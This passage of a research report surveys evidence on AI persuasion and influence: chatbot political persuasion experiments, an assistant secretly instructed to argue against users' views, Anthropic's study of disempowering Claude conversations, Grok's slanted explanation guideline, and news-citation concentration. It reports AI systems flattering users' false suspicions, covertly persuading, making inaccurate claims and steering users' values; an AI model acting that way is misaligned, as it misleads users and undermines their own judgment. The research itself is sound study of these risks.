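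Real recruiters might be less swayed by a biased AI than the participants were. The candidates had equivalent qualifications, so participants lost very little by following the AI and could use its recommendation as a tie-breaker. A recruiter would have more reason to object if the AI preferred a clearly weaker candidate, and would also have to work with the person hired. But recruiters often choose between similar candidates, and a small, consistent bias is hardest to notice in those cases.

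### Writing with an opinionated assistant

An AI can also affect what people think while helping them to write. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others received suggestions from an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The posts written with the assistant leaned towards its side, and so did the writers' own answers in a later survey. The survey answers are stronger evidence that the assistant affected people's views, because people may accept a suggested sentence in a post just to save typing.

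Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people, reported in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*. Most participants did not realise that the autocomplete suggestions were biased. Warning them about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce how far the suggestions shifted their attitudes. So a duty to warn users would not necessarily protect them, at least in this setting.

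Participants took the surveys right after writing, so the results can't show whether their new opinions lasted. Writing assistance is unusual because the user hasn't asked for anyone's opinion. Someone who asks which phone to buy knows the answer will be advice and can discount it, but someone who accepts an AI's suggested ending to a sentence may remember it as their own.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

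*Nature* and *Science* both published large experiments on political persuasion in December 2025. In the *Nature* paper (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had people talk to a chatbot that argued for a candidate in a national election. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that these conversations moved potential voters in three countries towards the candidate they had liked less. In the American part, more than 2,000 adults rated Kamala Harris against Donald Trump on a scale from 0 to 100. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the shift was a couple of percentage points, which he called "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign advertisements. Many participants still felt persuaded a month later.

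The *Science* paper set out to find the causes. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political positions with one of 19 language models. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the effect is the difference from a comparison group that had no persuasive conversation. In the average condition it was 9.4 points. The researchers then varied the model, its training and its instructions:

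| Change | Gain in persuasion, in points | Accuracy of the model's claims |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in initial training | 1.6 | Higher, if later training is the same |
| Newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one | 3.5 | 12.5 points fewer accurate claims |
| Second model picks the most persuasive of several replies | 2.3 | 2.2 points fewer accurate claims |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | Fell from 78 to 62 per cent for the newer GPT-4o |

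Model size affected persuasiveness less than post-training, the stage that shapes how a model answers after it has learned from its main body of text. The two versions of GPT-4o were about equally large and differed only in their post-training. Picking the best of several replies made a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. These methods could concentrate influence by letting a leading developer make its assistant more persuasive in ways that outsiders can't inspect, but they also let a group with little money build a persuasive chatbot of its own.

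Personalisation had little effect on persuasion. Giving the model information about the person, such as their age, politics or reasons for their view, added only 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalisation added more than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025) also found no clear advantage for tailored messages over a single generic one. It found no clear advantage for interaction with the AI either, but in the much larger *Science* experiments, a conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message.

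The best predictor of persuasion was the number of factual claims in a conversation. Each additional claim was associated with a further shift of 0.3 points, and instructing models to use facts worked better than instructing them to tell stories or appeal to the person's moral values. However, the models that made the most claims also tended to be less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues combined the most persuasive settings and estimated a shift of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start. With these settings, 30 per cent of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average.

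False claims don't seem to make a chatbot more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of producing a lot of information. If so, a rule against false statements would improve the information people receive, but a chatbot could still change their views substantially with a one-sided selection of true facts.

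A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained between 36 and 42 per cent of the original shift, so a shift of nine points would shrink to three or four. That is still a lot for a nine-minute conversation, although the experiment doesn't show whether the remaining effect would last for years.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in written conversations about ten British policy issues. The AI moved people by about 12.9 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary people and 7.2 for the best performers from an earlier persuasion tournament. A group of 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people by 8.3 points after choosing the issues and doing about eight hours of paid research. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI,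 against 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person.

The AI won largely by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and needed about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to a similar length and speed, it lost its lead over debaters who had spent another eight hours practising against it. A cap on the length and speed of replies would therefore limit influence in a way an inspector could check. However, it would also frustrate people who want long replies for ordinary uses, such as recipes, and a company could evade it by persuading people over several days.

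### Persuasion in everyday use

In all these political experiments, people talked about the chosen subject because researchers had paid them to. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested something closer to ordinary use of an assistant in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). They built a general-purpose assistant and recruited registered voters from three American states to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups. The first kept the normal assistant for eight weeks. The second had an assistant with secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The third kept the normal assistant and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey.

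The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale (0.034 standard deviations), and the true effect could be close to zero. The open conversation moved them by 0.49 points (0.36 standard deviations).

The assistant seldom had a chance to make its covert arguments. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of its users never encountered the subject, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. This rarity explains only part of why the covert arguments had less effect than the open conversation. Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect on people who did receive a covert argument was 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert arguments were also weaker because they were made in passing, with a median of 54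 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

The assistant had more influence when the conversation had a set topic. In an earlier week, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media and gave half of them an assistant instructed to present it favourably. Attitudes shifted by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 standard deviations remained three weeks later.

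Users of the covert assistant were also slightly more likely to feel that it was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they sent about as many messages as the other users, so their dissatisfaction had not yet reduced their use much. A company with few rivals would have less reason to worry about losing dissatisfied users.

These results make it less likely that a company could quietly swing a population's politics by changing an assistant's instructions. They are less reassuring about decisions such as which hotel to book, which credit card to get or which job applicant to hire. A user who asks which fitness tracker to buy gives the assistant an immediate opening to influence the choice, whereas in Velez and colleagues' eight-week experiment the opening had to arise in conversation. Nobody appears to have run a field experiment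 of this length on purchases or professional decisions, where the effect could be much larger.

An experiment on individuals cannot establish what share of influence an AI has over a whole population. If an assistant shifts support for a policy by two percentage points, a researcher working out its share would still need comparable estimates for newspapers, friends, politicians and other assistants, and the number of people each reaches. The effect may also change once everyone uses the assistant. People pass arguments on to one another, which could make the total effect larger than the sum of the individual effects, but opponents also respond, which could make it smaller.

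One gap in this research is the effect of competing advisers. In the *Nature* experiments, each person heard from a chatbot on one side, whereas a voter in a real campaign can ask a second assistant or watch the news. The two sources might cancel each other out, or the voter might believe whichever she turned to first. To find out, researchers would have to vary both advisers at once, preferably for long enough to see whether people come to depend on one of them. Eight weeks is long for an experiment of this kind, and Velez and colleagues saw no clear sign that the effect grew from week to week. None of these experiments can measure habits that form over several years.

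### From attitudes to decisions

Most persuasion experiments measure attitudes, but concern about concentrated influence is mainly about what people do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured both. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, a chatbot tried to persuade some participants to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, they had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. These participants were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had a chat about a neutral subject in the first experiment, and 19.7 points more likely in the second.

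The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. In the second experiment, the researchers compared eight strategies. Emphasizing facts about the issue changed attitudes the most but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. Combining all the strategies raised signing by 23.7 points. The researchers detected no correlation between the two effects across conditions, but they could easily have missed a moderate one because one experiment had only 15 conditions and the other had eight.

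A likely explanation is that the two effects occurred in different people. Attitudes changed mainly among those who had not supported the cause, while the additional signatures came mainly from those who already had. An AI can therefore change what supporters do without changing their opinions, and this effect would not show up in a survey of opinions. However, signing a petition takes only about a minute, and the same conversation might do much less to make someone change jobs or refuse an operation.

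Even if a decision depends on nothing but the person's attitude, the average shift doesn't determine how many decisions change. Suppose 1,000 people rate a proposal from 0 to 100 and vote for it if their rating is above 50. An AI then raises the average rating by exactly four points. The number of votes that change depends on where people started and who moved:

| Ratings at the start | Who moves | Votes that change |
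|---|---|---|
| 500 people at 20 and 500 at 80 | Everyone, by 4 points | 0 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 96 | Everyone, by 4 points | About 42 |
| 350 people at 20, 300 at 48 and 350 at 80 | Everyone, by 4 points | 300 |
| 500 people at 20 and 500 at 80 | 80 of the people at 20, by 50 points each | 80 |

So "four points" can mean that no votes change or that 300 do. In this simple case, a researcher can count the changes from each person's ratings before and after, but not from the average alone. The count also depends on the cut-off. When Velez and colleagues treated a question about a monthly payment of 1,500 dollars as an imaginary ballot, they found that the open conversation moved a net 21 per cent of votes in its direction. They counted neutral answers as votes against, so a person who went from neutral to mild support changed sides. The figure would be different if neutral people did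 not vote.

Applying such a figure to a population requires further guesses. Among a million users, 21 percentage points would be 210,000 votes. The covert assistant's estimated effect was one point, or 10,000 votes, with a margin of error from a loss of 16,000 to a gain of 37,000. Both calculations assume that every user is like the participants, that the election takes place immediately, that everyone votes and that nobody argues for the other side. The same experiment can therefore produce a large or small projection, depending on which exposure the writer uses.

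Experiments that count choices directly, as the hiring and petition experiments did, do not have to infer choices from attitudes. Using them to estimate AI's effect outside the laboratory still requires records of real use that show how often people get that kind of advice.

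## Audits and usage records of AI systems in service

The companies that run AI assistants hold most records of real use. Anthropic has published an analysis of its own records, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which covers 1.5 million conversations that members of the public had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. The study looked for disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation leaves a user with distorted beliefs, value judgments that are not their own, or actions at odds with their values. Researchers without access to such records have sent the same requests to many models and compared the answers, and pollsters have asked people how often they use AI.

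### Disempowerment potential in conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues illustrate the three risks with a person deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. An assistant might distort her view of reality by convincing her that the forest is degraded scrubland. It might distort her value judgment by pressuring her into putting economic needs above a forest she values. Or it might distort her action if she runs out of time, has it write her public comment, and submits a text that does not state her position.

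To protect users' privacy, the researchers had language models read the transcripts. One Claude model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger Claude model rated the level of each risk in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. Regularly asking the assistant what to do about significant matters counts as moderate potential for distorted action, and handing over many decisions in different parts of life counts as severe. The models then grouped similar conversations and summarised each group for the researchers.

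Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgments or actions was rarer, though each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5 per cent of those about health or about society and culture. The rate was below 1 per cent in software development, which accounted for about 40 per cent of all use. An assistant with fewer programmers among its users could therefore have a higher overall rate even if it gave the same answers.

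These figures are less precise than they look. The stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but that is a lenient test for a rare event. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, these errors would make up about two thirds of the severe cases of distorted belief.

A rate per conversation is also a poor measure of how many people are at risk. Someone who has ten conversations a week has 520 in a year. If severe potential for distorted beliefs occurred at random, that person would have about a one in three chance of encountering it at least once that year. The cases are probably concentrated among a smaller group who keep returning to the same subject.

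Claude rarely made things up in the conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs. More often it agreed emphatically with what the user already suspected, such as that relatives and officials were spying on them together, and the user then built on that agreement. In the other conversations, users mostly asked for a verdict on someone's character or for a message they could send word for word. Sycophantic agreement with users' suspicions could distort many users' beliefs without moving them towards any one view.

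### Why users approve, and why the rate rose

Sharma and colleagues also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three risks, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential were rated thumbs up more often than average. Ratings can only reflect harm that the user has noticed, and approval was above average even where the user had visibly adopted a false belief. Approval was well below average where the user had acted against their values or accepted a judgment that wasn't their own, and in those cases the user often expressed regret in the conversation.

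Oberman worries about this kind of reward, and describes a model in which an adviser builds reliance because users approve of it. A further test suggests the incentive may be weaker in actual training. Developers often train assistants with a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people would prefer. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used one of Anthropic's preference models to select among them. The selected answers were about as disempowering as the full set, so the preference model did not favor such answers, as users seemed to, but did not discourage them either.

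Disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, although it stayed below 10 per cent. The cause is unknown. Personal subjects became more common, but the rate also rose within those subjects. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 around the time of the increase, but the rise took several months, which a change of model alone would not explain. Users may have grown more willing to confide in Claude. The increase may also reflect only a change in who leaves ratings. As models make fewer obvious mistakes, fewer people give a thumbs down for a mistake, and personal conversations make up a larger share of the rated conversations.

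### From potential to harm, and from Claude to the market

An interaction can have potential for disempowerment without causing harm. Sharma and colleagues compare it with a visit to a doctor, who controls both the patient's treatment and much of what the patient understands about it. The doctor therefore has great potential to disempower the patient, but most patients are better off for having gone. Likewise, someone who asks Claude for a condolence letter and sends it unchanged may have said exactly what they meant. A person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the rating can only show that the person delegated something that depends on those values.

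The researchers found signs of actual harm. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018 per cent, users had done something they regretted, such as sending a message that Claude had drafted. The researchers treat these figures as minimums because someone who regrets a message may never tell the assistant. However, mistakes by the rating model could have made the figures too high.

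One company's transcripts can't establish how concentrated influence is. They omit what the same person asked ChatGPT, what her sister advised, and what she would have done without either. Claude's share of influence across the market would be small if few people used it, even if it steered every conversation. Anthropic's records would also be the same whether or not ChatGPT steered its users. Anthropic has published its rating instructions, so other companies could apply them to their own conversations. A regulator could then compare providers, but would still have to find out which users they share and whether they push those users in the same direction.

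The analysis also treats each conversation separately, so it can't follow a person whose reliance grows over months. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, followed 7,955 people through 140,000 chatbot sessions. They found that people settled early into ways of phrasing requests, and that how much people explored at the start was strongly correlated with their later habits and with whether they kept using the chatbot. In Oberman's formula, too, most of the change happens early. But these logs are mainly evidence about people's habits of asking a chatbot for things, which are different from habits of doing what it says.

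### Edits that lean the same way

AI can also influence people who never use an assistant, by editing what others write to them. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine language models draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control and nuclear energy. They told the models to preserve the voice and meaning of the original text. LinkedIn offered a similar writing tool for more than two years before withdrawing it.

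They then scored the original and edited texts from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by comparing each with human texts of known stance. The directional bias of an edit is the change in score, such as 0.1 for a post that goes from 0.6 to 0.7. The main analysis of posts used equal numbers for and against each topic, as far as the data allowed. With this balance, a model that only made every post more forceful would show little average bias, because the two sides would move in opposite directions. They also left out edits that reversed the writer's stance, since few people would publish those.

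Google's Gemma 3, the model described in most detail, shifted posts towards the "in favour" side on every topic in that analysis except atheism. Models from other families, including OpenAI's GPT, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, mostly leaned the same way on the same topics. A platform that replaced its supplier might therefore keep much the same bias, and ten platforms with ten different suppliers might all push their users in the same direction. This is a milder form of algorithmic monoculture than shared hiring software, because each user can still reject the edit.

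Models' stated opinions correlated only moderately (0.41) with their editing bias. On atheism, for example, their stated opinions were favourable, but their edits were biased against it. Auditors therefore have to test an editing tool's edits directly rather than rely on the model's stated opinions.

### How a network can enlarge a small push

To work out what such edits might do to a whole population, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a standard model of how opinions spread, which Friedkin and Johnsen published in 1990. Each person starts with an opinion between 0 and 1. In every round, the person's new opinion is a mixture of that starting opinion, with weight λ (lambda), and the opinions they see in other people's posts, with weight 1 − λ. So λ measures stubbornness. An AI edits each post before anyone reads it, and turns an opinion x into

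f(x) = m x + (1 − m) ν,

where ν (nu) is the opinion the AI pulls towards and m is the share of the writer's own opinion that survives the edit.

Suppose λ is 0.3 and m is 0.8. The average opinion starts at 0.40, and the AI pulls towards 0.8. Editing everyone's posts once raises the average opinion they express by 0.08, to 0.48. Readers give other people's posts a weight of 0.7, so their own average opinion rises by 0.056. In the next round, they write from these new opinions and the AI edits their posts again, which adds 0.056 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.031. The round after that adds about 0.018. The increases shrink each round and total about 0.127, which takes the average from 0.40 to 0.53, just past the midpoint.

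The final shift divided by the one-off push is the amplification factor:

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)).

Here the amplification factor is 0.7/0.44, or about 1.6. The formula holds if everyone is equally stubborn, the AI edits every post, and each person exerts as much influence in total as they receive. With λ at 0.6, the factor is 0.59, so the final shift is smaller than the one-off push. An AI that edits more heavily has a lower factor but moves opinion further. If m falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the factor drops to about 1.1, but the one-off push rises to 0.20 and the final shift to about 0.22.

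The researchers also ran simulations on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, with editing patterns estimated from Gemma's actual edits. When 60 per cent of users had the AI edit their posts on abortion, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off push. This is a ratio, so even at that maximum a push of 0.005 would move the average by less than 0.05. In the simpler formula, a factor of 8.9 requires λ to be about 0.1 or lower, which describes people who largely abandon their starting opinion. The simulations don't follow that formula exactly, but in them too the shift was larger when users were less stubborn.

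Nobody has yet observed this amplification on a real platform. The model leaves out campaigners' responses and news events, and it assumes that readers take every edited post as the writer's sincere view. But it also leaves out the edit's effect on the person who accepts it, which would add to the spread. In the co-writing experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, writers' own opinions moved towards the assistant's.

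### One instruction on X

Tsirtsis and colleagues also audited a feature available to readers at the time, the "Explain this post" button on X (formerly Twitter). The button asks Grok, a language model from xAI, for background on a post. X had published the instructions the button sends to Grok, so the researchers could reproduce them. They chose 39 posts in favour of abortion rights and 39 against, had Grok explain each five times, and obtained 1,170 separate claims. Another language model judged which side each claim supported.

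Grok's claims supported the post 35 per cent of the time and opposed it 10 per cent of the time when the post favoured abortion rights, compared with more than half and 4 per cent when the post was against abortion. After allowing for repeated claims about the same post, the gap in support was 24 percentage points, with a range of 9 to 38.

The instructions contained four guidelines on what makes a good explanation. The researchers removed each in turn and reran the test. One guideline was that Grok should "provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives" ("based" is internet slang for being unafraid of unpopular opinions). That guideline accounted for about 20 points of the gap. Without it, neither the gap in support nor the smaller gap in opposition was distinguishable from chance.

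This audit is persuasive because the researchers also tested Grok without the guideline. An uneven result alone could have an innocent explanation, for example that the anti-abortion posts in the sample contained more claims that Grok could document. But the posts were the same with and without the guideline, so the change in results must come from the guideline. Most of the lean therefore came from the deployer's instruction rather than the model's training, and the deployer could quickly remove that instruction. A rule that applied only to model training would not have covered it, and the researchers argue that existing European law probably doesn't either.

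The audit covers one subject and uses posts from 2016. It ran through xAI's API with the published instructions, so it would miss any differences in how the live feature behaves. It measured what Grok wrote but not what readers believed afterwards.

### Which news outlets AI systems cite

An AI system that answers questions about current affairs also selects which newspapers and broadcasters to cite. Carragher (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, measured how evenly AI systems distribute these citations. The study identified the owners of 9,761 news websites, mostly from Wikipedia and Wikidata, and calculated the concentration of news traffic in 77 countries with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of squared shares. It then calculated the same index for AI citations and took the ratio of the two.

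Suppose five outlets in a country have 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 per cent of the traffic, which gives an index of 2,250. If an AI system gives them 50, 25, 15, 5 and 5 per cent of its citations, the index is 3,400. The ratio is about 1.5, so the system concentrates attention more than readers do on their own.

The main data came from Ahrefs, a marketing-data company that records which websites five AI systems cite when they answer common search questions. The median ratios across countries were:

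| System | Grouped by outlet | Grouped by owner |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2.08 | 1.79 |
| Copilot | 1.60 | 1.33 |
| Google AI Overviews | 1.57 | 1.34 |
| ChatGPT | 1.35 | 1.33 |
| Grok | 1.23 | 1.11 |

A smaller data set added Perplexity and an older GPT model, bringing the total to seven systems. It showed the same tendency but covered few countries. Part of the excess may be unavoidable, since an answer has room for only a few sources. The Ahrefs questions are also weighted towards English and the United States.

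The systems tended to favor the same outlets, which makes their short lists of sources matter more. Their rankings of outlets within a country had a median correlation of 0.65 with one another. Carragher calculates that the correlation would have been about 0.26 if the systems had shared only a tendency to cite popular outlets. A second assistant therefore adds less variety than it seems to, as with the shared errors that Kim and colleagues measured.

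The language of the question also affects which outlets the systems cite. In the smaller data set, when people in 16 countries asked about the news in their national language, the systems cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with similar traffic. State-controlled outlets received 16.7 per cent of the citations to a country's own media when people asked in its language, and 6 per cent when they asked in English. Russia and China account for most of the difference. An auditor who tests only in English would miss it. However, an answer may cite a state broadcaster to report the government's claims without endorsing them.

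Carragher compares this effect with the October 2026 merger of Paramount Skydance and Warner Bros. Discovery, which raises the American index by 9.9 per cent. If all search traffic passed through Google's AI Overviews and readers divided their attention among outlets in proportion to the citations, the index would rise by 33.3 per cent. The second figure is hypothetical, because readers click on only about one AI citation in twenty. The more immediate effect may be that every outlet loses readers.

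Lewandowski's (2025) report for the German media authorities, *Integration von KI-Anwendungen in Suchmaschinen und ihre Auswirkungen auf die Meinungsvielfalt*, cites studies in which publishers lost between 18 and more than 50 per cent of their traffic to AI answers. Lewandowski accepts that an AI answer can expose a reader to more viewpoints by combining several sources, but is concerned about what those sources will be in a few years. Publishers that depend on advertising may produce less, while political parties, public relations agencies and lobby groups can afford to give their material away. An assistant could then cite a wide range of sources and still rely heavily on organisations with something to promote.

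### How many people use AI for news and advice

Concentrated citations matter more if many people get their news from AI, and so far few do. The Reuters Institute at the University of Oxford (2026) reports on a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Its chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10 per cent use a chatbot for news each week, up from 7 per cent a year earlier, and 1 per cent use one as their main source. Among the youngest group, 17 per cent use one for news weekly. Press Gazette notes that use did not rise in Britain or the United States.

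A third of people who use a chatbot for news have asked it whether a news source is reliable, so the chatbot is assessing sources they might use to check its answers. People also seem to overestimate how often they check. Across 27 markets, 9 per cent of people use chatbots for news and 4 per cent say they always or often click through to the original source, which is more than four in ten users. That is hard to reconcile with one click for every twenty citations, although a person who opens one link from each answer could truthfully say that they often click.

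American figures on getting news from chatbots depend on the wording of the question. Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* reports that in August 2025, 2 per cent of adults got news from chatbots often, 7 per cent sometimes and 16 per cent rarely. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, asked 5,119 adults in February 2026 what they used chatbots for, and 13 per cent mentioned news. The two results do not show whether this use grew or declined, because only the first question measured frequency.

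Guskin and Schreier (2026) report in *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* that 49 per cent of American adults use chatbots, up from 33 per cent in 2024, though the wording changed in between. About a quarter of adults use them daily. Among employed adults, 38 per cent use chatbots for tasks at work. At most a quarter of adults use them for medical advice, and 10 per cent for emotional support. Sixty per cent read the AI summaries above search results, so more people see AI answers in a search engine than in a chatbot. People see these summaries without choosing an assistant, and Google decides which searches get one. It omits them for some breaking news.

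Many chatbot users have tried more than one. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT leads as 49% of Americans adopt AI, changing search habits* reports that 44 per cent of adults have used ChatGPT, 24 per cent Gemini, 17 per cent Microsoft's Copilot and 14 per cent Meta AI. These shares add up to 99 per cent, though only 49 per cent of adults use any chatbot, so the average user has tried about two. The figures don't show whether people consult more than one chatbot about the same decision or get different advice from them.

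### Tests of whether models support agency or shift power

Benchmarks, standard sets of test questions, can compare models on equal terms before a company releases them. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on six behaviours that they think support human agency, a person's capacity to shape their own future. These include asking for missing information, correcting false statements, and declining to make important decisions for the user. In one test, a simulated user asks the model whether to quit a job and promises to do whatever it recommends. In another, the user asks for help with a statistics problem without being given the solution, and a model that gives the solution anyway loses seven of ten points.

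Overall support for agency was low to moderate. Anthropic's models scored highest on average but lowest on avoiding value manipulation, so a single total would hide the weakness most relevant to influence. In the value manipulation test, the user has an odd priority, such as a fondness for palindromes, and a model loses points if it steers the user towards money instead. This scoring is debatable, because a good friend might do the same. Sturgeon and colleagues warn against treating the scores as an objective measure of agency or as something to maximise.

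Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, tested ten leading models in conversations where another language model played a teenager or an adult for six turns. A separate language model judged the result against 809 criteria. The models behaved as desired in 68.7 per cent of the tests for beneficial conduct and avoided the harm in 53.1 per cent of the tests for harmful conduct. In a sample that experts reviewed, a majority of them agreed with the automated judge 83.3 per cent of the time.

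A benchmark failure rate of nearly half is compatible with severe disempowerment potential in fewer than one Claude conversation in a thousand. The benchmark consists of scenarios written so that a model is likely to go wrong, while most people who open Claude want help with code or an email. A benchmark can estimate how a model responds to a risky request, but usage records are needed to find out how often people make one.

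Who a model helps also affects who gains power. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) put 576 requests about power to 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese developers. The models refused 3.1 per cent of requests in which the user would gain power without anyone else losing it, such as help in winning a promotion. They refused 14.5 per cent when the user wanted someone else to lose power, and 23.6 per cent when the user wanted to take power from others for themselves. The refusal rate for these power grabs rose from 13.8 per cent when the target was one person to 41.3 per cent when it was a whole society.

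The models also treated nationalities differently. They were more willing to help people from other countries take power from Americans than to help Americans take power from them, yet they favoured American users who would gain power without anyone losing it. Martorell and colleagues found no sign that American and Chinese developers' models differed in this, so here too a mixture of suppliers would not cancel the bias. The bias was small, however. When one party was American and the other Chinese, refusal rates differed by at most 1.7 percentage points depending on who was asking. The models were more reluctant to help a user who claimed to be an AI agent, especially when the request would shift power.

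A refusal protects the target only if the user can't get the same help elsewhere. Average refusal rates in the benchmark ranged from about 1 per cent for the most compliant model to 35 per cent for the strictest, and users can switch models in seconds. Each company's refusals are therefore easier to avoid when there are many providers. The benchmark counts only refusals, so it doesn't measure the quality of the help models gave.

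### Reach, reliance and direction

To estimate how much influence a system has, and which way it pushes, an investigator needs its reach, people's reliance on it and the direction of its advice. Each source of evidence covers part of this:

| Evidence | Reach | Reliance | Direction of push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys by Gottfried and colleagues and the Reuters Institute | Share of people who use each product or purpose | Reported use, not whether people follow the advice | None |
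| Claude conversations rated by Sharma and colleagues | One provider only | Signs of delegation within a conversation | None across users |
| Chat logs analysed by Zhu and colleagues | None | Habits of asking, over time | None |
| Edits and explanations tested by Tsirtsis and colleagues | None | Assumed in the network model | Towards one side of an issue |
| Citations counted by Carragher | None | None | Towards particular outlets and owners |
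| Benchmarks by Sturgeon and colleagues and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues | None | Whether models encourage it, with simulated users | Partly, where a model steers a user's values |
| Requests tested by Martorell and colleagues | None | None | For or against certain users |

Combining the rows doesn't fill the gaps, because they concern different people, products and decisions. For example, they can't show how much ChatGPT affects American opinion about gun control. Surveys found that 44 per cent of American adults have used ChatGPT, and in the editing tests models tended to push texts in favour of gun control. But nobody has measured how many posts about guns Americans write with ChatGPT, how often they accept its wording, or how many readers change their minds as a result. Depending on the guesses for those three numbers, the effect could be negligible or large.

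Velez and colleagues came closer to a complete measurement in their eight-week experiment because they had built the assistant, but they could measure its effect only on the people they recruited. A company with a billion users could run the same kind of test on a small random sample, with the users' consent, by varying one instruction and comparing what people then did. It would still need outside records for many decisions. When a customer asks its assistant about credit cards, the company has the assistant's answer, but the bank has the application, and only the customer knows what she asked another assistant, such as Gemini.

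## Transparency duties for AI-mediated decisions, and tests of whether they work

Companies hold most of the records that could show whether an AI system influenced a decision. Transparency laws make them release some of this information, usually to the person the decision is about. The most important are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data in the European Union since 2018; the EU's AI Act of 2024; and new rules on automated decisions in California and Colorado.

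### Five things a company can disclose

Suppose a letting agency turns down a woman's application for a flat. It could tell her that software scored the application, that the score counted for half of the decision, or that a late payment lowered the score. It could also tell her that the software's maker sells insurance to landlords, and so profits when they worry about tenants, or that the software changed one outcome in eight across 40,000 applications. If the late payment was recorded by mistake, knowing about it would let her correct the record. A regulator concerned about concentration most needs the figure for all 40,000 applications, which would hardly help her.

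Laws most often require companies to disclose only that they use AI. Under the AI Act, the provider of a chatbot must make sure people know they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires notice before AI materially influences a decision about someone's job, home, loan, insurance, education, health care or public benefits. A prominent public notice near the application form is enough. According to Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, California also requires businesses to explain at this stage which categories of personal information affect the output, whether the output is the only factor in the decision, and what part a human plays.

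Colorado requires a company to explain how much an AI system counted in a decision only after an adverse outcome, such as a refusal or much worse terms. The explanation must be in plain language and is due within 30 days. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, gives the example of an employer who tells a rejected candidate that an automated score had the same weight as the interviewers' scores. This official weight may understate the automated score's influence, because interviewers who saw the automated score first may have moved their own scores towards it.

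The GDPR, California's rules and Colorado's draft all require some explanation of why the system produced its output, but few rules require a company to disclose whose instructions or money shaped that output. A refused applicant in Colorado can ask for the name of the system, its developer and the sources of her personal data, but not for the developer's commercial interests or the instructions it gave the model. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to label advertisements and identify who paid for them. None of these four sets of rules requires a company to publish its assistant's system prompt. X published Grok's anyway, which made the audit of Grok's explanations possible.

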